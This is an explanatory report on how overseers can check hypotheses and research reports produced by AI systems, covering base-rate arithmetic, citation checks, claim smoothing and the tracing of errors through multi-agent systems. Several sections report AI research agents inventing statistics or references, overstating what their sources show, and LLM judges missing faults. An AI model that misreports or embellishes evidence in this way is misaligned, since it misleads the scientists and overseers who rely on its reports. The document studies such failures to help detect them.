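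Whether the shorter list was better depends on the answer key. Filtering lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.41 per cent against a key from all later medical abstracts, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 per cent against later COVID-19 abstracts and from 0.004 to 0.04 per cent against a key of only important statements. However, the same kind of classifier had chosen the statements in that last key. By that key, the shorter list of 12,512 candidates also had only about five correct ones, while the unfiltered list had roughly 470. The shorter list is at least short enough for a team of experts to read, which may justify losing most of the correct candidates.

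### Unconfirmed candidates and trivial ones

The other 99.84 per cent of candidates are not all false, because the answer key omits anything nobody has studied yet. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* also notes that a hypothesis can take years or decades to win general acceptance or rejection, so a ten-year window is too short to confirm some true ones. Researchers who test a candidate and find nothing often don't publish the result, so refuted candidates look the same as untested ones in the later literature. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, suspect that this habit has also shaped what language models learn.

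A failed test may not refute the idea being tested. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents and tests new methods for AI research. Human experts examined 300 of its failed trials and found that about 60 per cent had stopped early because of implementation errors. Those trials provide almost no evidence about whether the ideas were good.

Some confirmed candidates are trivial pairs, such as "at home" and "cancer patient" in Preiss's unfiltered list, so the share of candidates worth having could be higher or lower than 0.16 per cent. That figure is the share that later papers happened to state, and the calculation below uses it only because nobody has a better one for a list of this size.

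### How strict a check has to be

Let b be the base rate, s the share of right candidates that a check passes (its sensitivity), and f the share of wrong candidates that it passes (its false-pass rate). Out of all candidates, the check passes a share bs that is right and a share (1 − b)f that is wrong. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

If 0.16 per cent of 100,000 candidate connections are right, there are 160 right ones. A check that passes 90 per cent of the right candidates and 5 per cent of the wrong ones accepts 144 right candidates and 4,992 wrong ones. The check improves the odds that a candidate is right eighteenfold, but only about 2.8 per cent of the candidates it accepts are right.

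For half of the accepted candidates to be right, the check can pass no more than 144 wrong ones, which means a false-pass rate of about 0.14 per cent. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the check passed every right candidate, the false-pass rate would still have to be 0.16 per cent. (An overseer can estimate the rate with decoys, which are candidates known to be wrong.)

Several weaker checks can in principle replace one strict check. If a second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 34 per cent of the candidates that pass both are right. A third such check raises this to 90 per cent, but the three together reject more than a quarter of the right candidates. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Three language models trained on the same reviews may all accept the same plausible mistake, in which case the third check adds very little.

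Mathematics provides a real example of an imperfect check on many candidates. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13, or 6.5 per cent of the 200, correctly answered the question he intended.

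A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by strict rules, so it almost never passes faulty logic. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) required formal verification of every solution to 68 open problems, and the best model solved two. Nobody had to sift through wrong proofs for the other 66, so the low success rate did little harm. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification does not catch a misread question. No comparable checker exists for the claim that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's.

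### Choosing the best of many

A system can also keep generating candidates until one passes the check. The formula above has no term for the number of attempts, so a candidate that passes on the thousandth try is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first, provided the base rate and error rates stay the same. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false passes therefore cap the accuracy of this method, regardless of computing power. In their programming experiments, which used incomplete unit tests as the check, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from wrong answers.

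Picking the top-scoring candidates from a long list can do better, but only if the highest scores are reliable. Suppose a scoring method ranks a random right candidate above a random wrong one 92 per cent of the time, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The top seven of the same 100,000 candidates would then include about four right ones, which is a very good shortlist. But if one wrong candidate in 1,000 has a feature that earns it a top score, such as a very common linking term, about 100 wrong candidates will be at the top of the list, even though the method's average accuracy has barely changed.

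A longer list contains more right answers and more of these exceptions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on mathematics and programming in which drawing more samples kept raising the chance that at least one was right, but the success rate of automatic methods for picking out a right one levelled off well below that chance. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual scores persisted however many samples a model drew, and that false positives were more common on harder problems. Anyone who receives the selected candidate should therefore ask how many others the system generated.

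### Do language models start from a better list?

Language models could help by judging the candidates that an older method produces, as *SKiM-GPT* does for statistical associations between biomedical terms. This can lower the false-pass rate but doesn't change the base rate. The models could also write the hypotheses themselves, producing dozens instead of millions, in the hope that a larger share are right.

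So far, the evidence that language models can judge hypotheses well is weak. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 models had written about the puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. Three language models then rated hypotheses on the same scales, and their scores never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The models gave almost everything a moderately good mark, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. These were 2025 models, and the scientists' ratings may also be wrong. Still, models that rarely give low marks are of little use for filtering a list of mostly wrong hypotheses.

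*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on generation. Its system read papers on 50 machine-learning topics in two-month batches and wrote about 17 hypotheses per topic. Later papers matched 5.8 per cent of these, compared with 3.0 per cent when a model got all the papers in one prompt. The 5.8 per cent figure is about 36 times the rate in Preiss and Stevenson's best list, but the two rates measure different things. A "match" means that another language model rated the similarity between a hypothesis and a later paper at least 6 out of 10. It shows that the field moved in that direction, not that the hypothesis was true.

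Tao and colleagues also ran a more elaborate version that recorded what had prompted each hypothesis. Overall, only 1.4 per cent of its hypotheses had a match. Hypotheses that bridged separate subareas, the closest thing to a cross-literature claim, did no better, with about 5 matches out of 353. Those prompted by several recent papers reaching similar conclusions did best, at 3.8 per cent. The system was therefore better at predicting the next step in a busy area than at finding neglected connections.

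DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them in experiments, and 21 improved on the best existing methods. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three tasks, and the success rate was effectively zero. If those 300 had been as good as the ideas the system chose to test, about six should have succeeded, so the selection probably helped. The low rate among random ideas also suggests that the model's unfiltered output was not very good. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), about ten ideas yielded one success, but the goal was more modest, a single improvement on a given paper, and people screened out some ideas beforehand.

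The next table applies the earlier check, with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-pass rate, to these starting points. Each row uses its source's definition of "right".

| Starting list | Base rate | Right among accepted | False-pass rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-filtered pairs (Preiss and Stevenson) | 0.16% | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| All ideas (Weng and colleagues) | 0.42% | 7% | 0.38% |
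| Ideas chosen for testing (Weng and colleagues) | 1.9% | 26% | 1.8% |
| Hypotheses on 50 topics (Tao and colleagues) | 5.8% | 53% | 5.5% |

If the higher base rates are real, they matter more than any likely improvement in the check. But a success rate can rise just because success is defined generously. *DeepQuest* (2026), a system for Alzheimer's research, produced findings on 40 of 42 tasks, counting possible new discoveries, extensions of earlier work and rediscoveries. The coding agent Codex produced 33 findings from the same hypotheses, of which only 14 were possible new discoveries. The difference between 40 and 33 must therefore come from how the two systems investigated and reported the hypotheses.

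A high success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a laboratory test in which 3 of 12 drug combinations that GPT-4 proposed for breast cancer beat the positive controls. One cannot tell how much the model contributed without knowing how many of 12 random combinations of similar drugs would have done the same.

To show that language models raise the base rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample from everything a model proposes, before anyone discards the weak ideas, and a matching sample from an older method on the same topics. They would then have to test both samples in the same way, defining success in advance and keeping the testers from knowing which method produced each candidate. They would also have to report how many known connections each method missed, since a model can raise its success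 rate by proposing only safe ideas. None of the studies above does all of this. It would also be expensive, because reliably distinguishing a 2 per cent success rate from a 1 per cent one requires testing about 2,300 candidates from each method.

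## Checking that the cited papers support the synthesis

An overseer who picks one claim from such a list can begin with the first of the five questions, whether the cited papers contain the findings. Software can help more with this question than with the others because the answer is in a handful of documents that anyone can open.

### Claim, source, verdict

In the standard procedure, a program splits the report into claims with their citations and fetches each cited document, then a person or a language model judges whether the document supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for reports that cite web pages. It tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the claim's topic, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. A claim fails the last test if the page contradicts it, omits it or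 leaves it uncertain.

If a report states that a 1985 trial found that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, a competent check will expose an invented trial, a wrong date, or a real trial that found that viscosity rose. A dead link is weak evidence that a paper was invented, since the page may have moved or be behind a paywall. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) instead looked up each reference in several bibliographic databases. A model then compared the reference with the database record to catch errors such as a real identifier attached to an invented description. For the worst of the AI research systems they audited, 21 per cent of references matched no known publication.

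Checkers usually report two scores, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives typical definitions. Citation recall measures how well the citations support the claims, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Citation precision measures whether the cited passages contain information relevant to the claim. These scores are different from the precision and recall of a list of candidate connections. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one.

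This procedure checks each claim only against its own citations, so a faithful summary of a misleading paper will pass, as will a report that ignores half of the evidence. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no current benchmark covers the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability.

### Error rates, old and new

Older systems such as SemRep made their reading errors when they extracted relations from text. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* describes how SemRep splits a text into sentences, matches noun phrases to entries in a medical thesaurus, and applies rules to find the relation between them. A mistake at any step can produce a relation that isn't in the text.

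SemRep's database, SemMedDB, grew to about 98 million relations from 29 million papers. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* reports that 329 of 396 relations (83 per cent) from one filtered search were right, and 376 of 435 (86 per cent) from an improved search. Even at the better rate, both links in an A–B–C chain would be right only about three times in four, assuming independent errors. SemRep is less reliable without such a filter. In *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020) found that 55 to 69 per cent of the relations it extracted from a hand-labelled test set were right, depending on how strictly they scored a match. It found only 34 to 42 per cent of the relations stated in the texts, less than earlier estimates had suggested.

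Language models can handle much more complicated statements, but their citations are not clearly more reliable. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions that required several sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of cited pages were on topic. But the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who follows a link to a relevant page therefore still knows very little about whether the page supports the claim.

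When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims passing the fact check fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. Longer searches may also lead models to make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. Some of the failures could come from the scoring, because the program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model did not take from that source.

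Newer systems differ widely too. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) scored nine research systems on evidence, combining the quality of the sources with how well they supported the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores are not percentages of faithful claims. When judging which of two reports had better evidence, or whether they tied, the automatic evaluator agreed with people only 59 per cent of the time, its lowest agreement on any of five qualities. The large gaps between systems are probably real, but small ones are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

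Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model as judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such judges by introducing one fault into a report, or into the record of an agent's work, and checking whether the judge scored the original higher. The best judge of whole reports scored the original higher for 47.5 per cent of the faults. It therefore missed about half of them, though this doesn't mean it did worse than a coin toss, because ties counted as failures.

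AI judges detected more faults when they scored the affected passages instead of whole reports. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 38 to 55 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5 to 57 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that some faults, such as straying from the topic, are easier to see in the whole report, so a careful checker would score both the passages and the whole report. Human checkers, such as the scientists who audited Kosmos, can avoid the weaknesses of AI judges but can cover only a sample.

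### Smoothing

Even if every citation supports its sentence, the conclusion can be too strong. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They count a claim as smoothed if it combines evidence into a conclusion that some of the evidence supports at least in part, but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

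Their method starts by copying out a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, with all their hedges. Two agents then go through every document the report cites. The support agent collects quotations that back each conclusion, and the skeptic agent collects quotations that contradict, limit or qualify it. The method then groups both agents' quotations together by aspect, meaning the part of the conclusion they bear on.

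One report, for example, concluded that image generators built on discrete tokens looked more promising than those built around Stable Diffusion. The support agent found a paper in which Emu3, a token-based model, beat the Stable Diffusion model SDXL in human ratings. The skeptic agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic benchmark. Both quotations went under the same aspect, where the judge could compare them directly. Counting papers for and against the conclusion would not have worked, because both quotations came from the same paper.

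The judge, GPT-5, then gives a score from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern the claim "fish oil lowers blood viscosity".

| Score | Change needed | Example of what the cited papers might contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Consistent falls in viscosity |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Consistent falls, except in one small trial at a low dose |
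| 3 | Revise the scope or certainty | Falls only in people whose blood was unusually viscous |
| 4 | Recast as narrower or mixed | About as many good trials with no effect as with a fall |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | Effects on platelet clumping, with no evidence on viscosity |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. They tested seven systems on 125 research questions in four sets. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest share across the four sets.

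| System | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

No system got below 22 per cent on any set. The systems often combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. One report claimed that three techniques for making AI models more efficient would together prevent slow responses in very large models, but the cited papers had studied the techniques separately. Cross-literature claims always combine findings in this way, so a system that states one as a result rather than a hypothesis has almost certainly overstated what its sources show.

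Two of the researchers rated 73 claims themselves to validate the scores. They gave the same score on 58 per cent of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96 per cent. GPT-5 agreed with the first rater about as often, matching exactly on 56 per cent and coming within one point on 93 per cent. But the first rater agreed on only 62 per cent of the claims that GPT-5 marked as materially smoothed, so the shares in the table are rough.

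The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems. On the rated claims, GPT-5's average scores for Luna and Gemini Deep Research differed by 1.3 points, while the first rater's differed by 0.75. Two other judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave higher scores throughout. All the judge models ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order as the human did, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any percentage.

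Some smoothing happens because the agents don't read most of what they cite. Luna opened only 19 per cent of its cited pages, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, Luna relied mostly on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are rarely long enough to include a paper's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, material smoothing fell from 29 to 12 per cent of Luna's claims and from 61 to 25 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Either change alone reduced smoothing much less. But the score does not penalise excessive caution, so a system could also improve it by hedging every claim.

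### Evidence that the report left out

The skeptic agent reads only the papers that the report cites, so a conclusion can get a perfect score even if the system cites five trials in which fish oil worked and leaves out five in which it did not. This can easily happen without any intent to mislead, when the system finds a supporting paper, searches for more like it, and stops before it reaches the contrary ones.

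Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, compare the documents an agent reads with a pool of candidate documents fixed before the search begins. Each document has a score from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it), and the target is the average over the whole pool. If the pool has five documents at +1 and five at −1, the target is 0. An agent that reads four documents at +1 and one at −1 gets an average of 0.6.

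Their method estimates the target without having the agent read the entire pool. A model first predicts every document's score from information available before the search. The documents the agent does read show how far off the predictions are. The basic estimate is

m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Y − m) / (N p s),

where m̄ is the average prediction over the N documents in the pool, K is the maximum number of search rounds, and the sum runs over the documents read. For each of these, Y is the actual score, m the predicted one, p the probability that the agent would choose that document, and s the probability that the search would last until that round. If the agent was four times as likely to open a supporting paper as an opposing one, the prediction error on an opposing paper gets four times the weight.

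This estimate is right on average but can be far off when the agent has read only a few documents, so Xiao and colleagues move it part of the way back towards m̄. On 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, the adjusted method reduced the average error by 9 per cent compared with a simple average of the documents read. Whether supporting or opposing papers were listed first had 39 per cent less effect. With a publicly available research agent on a different set of questions, the reductions were 60 per cent for the average error and 87 per cent for the effect of order.

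If the agent could never have reached some of the documents, Xiao and colleagues give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a fifth of the pool is out of reach and the rest averages 0.5, on a scale from −1 (entirely against the claim) to 1 (entirely for it). The missing fifth could average anything from −1 to 1, so the true average lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

The method requires a record of the agent's selection probabilities, which a user of a commercial system is unlikely to have. Somebody also has to assemble the pool, and the method won't find any paper left out of it. Where a good systematic review exists, an overseer can get much of the benefit by comparing its list of studies with the report's citations. Otherwise, a second agent can run its own search for contrary results, preferably with different search terms and a different database.

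Searching for evidence against each link separately helps. For the fish oil claim, one search would look for trials in which fish oil failed to lower blood viscosity, and another for Raynaud's patients with normal blood viscosity. Each covers a much smaller literature than a search on the whole claim and everything related to it. Either search could still miss a contrary paper, especially one that uses different terms.

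### Finding the agent that made the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. An unsupported sentence in the report could have come from any of them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace such errors with a sequence of four tests that compare each agent's output with the material it received.

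1. Find all the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If together they do not fully support it, the agent has hallucinated, meaning that it added something of its own.
2. Set aside the passages that came without citations. If the rest are not enough, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent dropped them.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. If these are not enough, the agent left out a necessary citation.

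The tracing starts with the final report. If the orchestrator passes all four tests, the method repeats them on whichever agent wrote the supporting passages. It continues backward this way until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open-source systems. Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit scored low for different reasons. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents, which makes a claim hard to check but not necessarily false. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source for it.

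In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although the researcher agent made mistakes far more often (in 71 per cent of sampled sentences, against 31 per cent for the orchestrator). This may be partly because the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

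The method's verdict matched that of human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences from AI-Q. It is therefore better for finding which part of a system needs work than for settling a dispute about one sentence. Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs separately. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall from about 65 to 70 per cent, but the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points.

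### Attaching evidence to every claim

A system can make this checking easier by recording the evidence for each claim as it writes. ScientistOne, built by Meng and colleagues at Google, runs its own computing experiments and writes papers about them. In its first draft, every factual claim has a tag that points to a specific record, such as a line in an experiment log, an entry in a file of scores, or a reference. A program confirms that the record exists and that any reported score matches it. After the system turns the draft into prose, another component checks each claim against its record again, because rewording can introduce errors.

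Meng and colleagues compared 15 papers from ScientistOne with 15 from each of four other systems. All 337 of ScientistOne's references were real. Its reported scores matched a fresh run of the code in all 12 papers where they could check, and its description of the method matched the code in 14 of 15. Depending on the system, the other papers' scores matched in as few as 42 per cent of cases, and their method descriptions matched in 20 to 80 per cent.

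The evidence is much stronger for numbers than for claims about other papers. A program can compare a reported score with a log exactly, but ScientistOne uses a language model to check its claims about other papers, and only against their abstracts. An abstract may leave out the dose, the patients who dropped out, or a secondary result that went in the opposite direction. The finished paper also omits the tags, so an overseer needs the system's working files to follow them.

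*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to published chemistry. It used language models to extract 2.4 million claims from 147,000 papers, and stored each claim with a verbatim quotation and the DOI (a permanent identifier) of its source. GPT-5.5 was tested on 30 questions that required several papers. All the DOIs it cited were real when it used AskChem, compared with 88.3 per cent when it answered from memory. In one answer from memory, 6 of 14 DOIs did not exist.

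AskChem also records relations between claims, including contradictions, which an overseer can use to look for omitted evidence. One of the researchers, a chemist, checked a sample of these relations and found that the recorded type was correct in 143 of 146 clear cases. This check doesn't measure how many contradictions the system missed. The collection also covers only a fraction of chemistry.

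Yan and colleagues state that these records show where a claim came from but do not prove that the system read the source correctly. A claim that a catalyst "works at room temperature" could have a real DOI and a genuine quotation even if the quoted sentence describes a different catalyst. Anyone who compares the claim with the quotation can find this mistake quickly. But if the quoted sentence is accurate and the next one limits it to a single solvent, the overseer has to open the paper to see the limit.

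## Checking the reasoning that joins separate findings

Even if both findings about blood viscosity are in the cited papers and are correct, none of those papers contains the inference that fish oil could treat Raynaud's. The overseer can't check that inference against a source and has to judge the reasoning itself.

### How two true links can give a false connection

The direction of each effect matters. The term "blood viscosity" links both fish oil and a drug that dehydrates patients to Raynaud's, but fish oil thins the blood and the drug thickens it. A program that records only which terms appear together would propose both. One way to tell them apart is to write +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease, then multiply the treatment's effect by the change found in the disease. Viscosity is raised in Raynaud's, so fish oil gives −1, a possible treatment, and the dehydrating drug gives +1,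 a possible danger. A program that misses one "not" in either paper will get the answer backwards.

The two sets of papers may also describe different conditions. If the volunteers whose blood became thinner took ten grams of fish oil a day, a one-gram capsule may have no measurable effect. If they all had very high blood fats, the result may not apply to a typical Raynaud's patient. The findings may also concern different parts of the body. Bananas contain serotonin, and many antidepressants raise serotonin activity in the brain, but bananas don't treat depression this way because serotonin from food cannot pass from the blood into the brain.

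Correlations cause a less obvious problem, because they do not carry over from one link to the next. If A and B have a correlation of r, and B and C have a correlation of s in the same group of people, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

If, in the same group of people, A and B have a correlation r of 0.6 and B and C have a correlation s of 0.6, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so people with more of A could tend to have less of C. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if r² + s² is greater than 1, so two equal correlations would each have to exceed about 0.71. This guarantee does not hold if the two correlations come from different groups of people. A positive correlation between A and C would still not show that changing A changes C.

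Sometimes the two links use the same word for different concepts. Cold sets off Raynaud's attacks and rhinoviruses cause colds, so a program that matches words can connect Raynaud's with rhinoviruses. Preiss and Stevenson give the example of ventilators, which treat chronic obstructive lung disease, or COLD, and so could be falsely linked to rhinoviruses.

Preiss and Stevenson (2016), in *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery*, tried to measure how much such confusion matters. They ran one discovery method with four ways of assigning meanings to ambiguous terms, including random choice. The most accurate, a program called MetaMap, also scored highest in a time-sliced test of discovery, and the other three scored only 3 to 4 per cent as much. The researchers conclude that better handling of ambiguity improves discovery. But they had scaled the scores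 by the number of candidates, and MetaMap produced 4.6 billion while the others produced 133 to 176 million, also 3 to 4 per cent as many. The unscaled scores must therefore have been nearly equal, so the experiment is weak evidence that MetaMap's list was any better.

A language model that reads whole sentences should seldom confuse "cold" meaning a viral illness with "cold" meaning a low temperature. Gene names are probably harder, because a name like NAP1 can refer to at least five different genes.

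### Typed relations and discovery patterns

Recording how two concepts relate, as SemRep does, prevents some of these mistakes. It also helps identify links that are correct but useless. *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?* gives the example of "has precise ingredient", a relation that is unlikely to lead to anything new.

Hristovski, Friedman and colleagues, in *Exploiting Semantic Relations for Literature-Based Discovery*, went further and made direction part of the search. They introduced discovery patterns, which are sets of conditions that the extracted relations must meet before a system proposes a connection. They described two patterns for finding treatments:

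- In the first, a disease involves a change in some substance or body function, and a drug causes the opposite change. Fish oil and Raynaud's fit this pattern.
- In the second, two diseases involve the same change, so a drug that treats one of them might treat the other.

To illustrate the first pattern, the team searched for physiological concepts that appeared with Raynaud's. Blood viscosity ranked eighth of 230 and platelet clumping seventeenth. A language-analysis program then found five statements that viscosity rises in Raynaud's, and others that a main component of fish oil lowers it. These opposite directions fit the pattern, but the team already knew which two concepts to follow. The exercise therefore shows that the pattern can represent Swanson's reasoning, but doesn't show that the pattern would have picked fish oil from everything the other 228 concepts lead to.

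They tried the second pattern on Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. From 5,511 papers, the program extracted 310 relations in which something changes in Huntington's, and a clinician picked out 35 concepts of interest. One was insulin, which the program had found was reduced. Diabetes also involves reduced insulin, so the team proposed insulin as a treatment for Huntington's.

Both diseases may show the same change, but the example sentence that Hristovski and colleagues give for Huntington's is about genetically modified mice. They also cite evidence that Huntington's patients develop diabetes about seven times as often as other people. Neither finding shows that insulin would improve the brain's use of glucose, which is the benefit they hoped for. They did not measure how often either pattern gives a right answer.

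The first pattern can also fail when a change helps the body cope with the disease. People with severe anaemia often have a fast heartbeat, which helps to deliver enough oxygen. Beta blockers slow the heart, so under this pattern they would count as a candidate treatment for anaemia, but they would remove the compensation without treating the anaemia. An overseer therefore has to check what the change does in the disease as well as its direction.

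Later work applied the idea to many linking terms at once. *Integration of Data from Omic Studies with the Literature-Based Discovery* describes a search for treatments for diabetic retinopathy that began with laboratory measurements of which genes were more or less active than normal. The next step was to look for substances with a stabilising effect on as many of those genes as possible. Ahlers, Hristovski and colleagues (2007), in *Using the Literature-based Discovery Paradigm to Investigate Drug Mechanisms*, instead used a pattern to look for the substances through which antipsychotic drugs might work.

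Simple checks on the direction of an effect are still useful with language models. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts tested hypotheses on data and confused the direction in under 1 per cent of analyses, for example by reporting support for a hypothesis when the effect went the other way. An AI auditor that could read each analyst's entire transcript did not catch these errors consistently. The researchers corrected them with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the predicted sign. This rule is easy to automate for a number in a table, but applying it to a sentence in a paper first requires extracting the sign correctly.

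### Models as judges of a chain

Vasu and colleagues trained HypER, a small language model, to tell valid chains of medical papers from invalid ones. Each chain consists of abstracts in date order, typically about ten, with each paper citing the one before. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, built the valid chains by judging whether each paper depended on or was inspired by the one before it. The researchers made invalid chains by replacing papers in the middle with irrelevant ones, or by switching partway to an irrelevant paper and continuing with a coherent chain from there.

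Training raised the model's accuracy from 77 to 85 per cent when it saw only the chain, and from 56 to 86 per cent when it also saw the hypothesis at the end. The model was much worse at identifying which papers broke the chain. Only about 30 per cent of the papers it named had done so, and it found about a third of those that had. An overseer who is warned that something is wrong in a ten-paper chain therefore still has to do most of the reading.

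The team also found that the average similarity between consecutive abstracts was 0.988 in valid chains and 0.987 in invalid ones, so similarity is almost useless for checking whether one paper follows from another.

HypER's accuracy depends on labels from the larger model, which agreed with human experts on only 63 per cent of a 50-item sample. The only kind of fault was an irrelevant paper, so HypER might well accept a chain in which every paper is relevant but one effect has the wrong sign. These chains are also quite unlike a cross-literature claim, because their papers cite each other, while the difficult step in a cross-literature claim connects papers that do not cite each other.

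General-purpose models did poorly at a related task, deciding whether one medical condition causes another. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 17 hypotheses, one of which was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The hypotheses came from a study of diabetic patients' repeat visits to emergency rooms. Four clinicians had assessed them, and 11 of the 17 were supported.

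The models judged 9 to 14 of the 17 hypotheses correctly, but accepting every one would have scored 11. Each model rejected only one to three of the six unsupported hypotheses. Five of the eight models accepted all the supported hypotheses and five of the six unsupported ones, a false-pass rate of 83 per cent. A check with that rate multiplies the odds that an accepted claim is right by only 1.2.

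A model had to cite three papers for each hypothesis it accepted. The share of cited papers that existed ranged from zero for Mistral to 58 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fewer still supported the hypothesis. When Gemini did reject a hypothesis about high blood fats, it reasoned well that age, other illnesses and use of healthcare could explain their association with vaccination.

Ahmed and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it probably understates what a good checker can do now. The models were old by the standards of late 2026, and several answered from memory. The prompt also told each model to imagine it was "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis", which encourages it to agree. An overseer who uses a model this way should at least also ask for the best case against the claim.

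### How often Kosmos's reasoning held up

The most direct evidence about joining findings comes from the November 2025 audit of Kosmos. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each statement as supported or refuted. The experts could read the report but not the code or cited papers behind a statement, so they had to find their own evidence.

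The experts checked statements about data by redoing the analysis, and statements about earlier findings by searching the literature. For synthesis statements, which interpret or combine results, they assumed that the background in the report was correct and judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count (inferred) | 95% interval |
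|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages and the total of 102. The counts are inferred from these as the only whole numbers that fit, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The figure for synthesis is very imprecise, but the gap between it and the other two types combined is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The intervals treat the statements as independent, although statements from the same three reports may share mistakes. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which may have raised the scores a little.

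One supported inference came from an experiment on mice. Researchers had activated the same brain cells in two groups but let only one group cool down. Two substances rose together only in the cooled mice, so Kosmos attributed the pattern to temperature. The expert agreed, because the comparison had ruled out the activation of the brain cells as the explanation.

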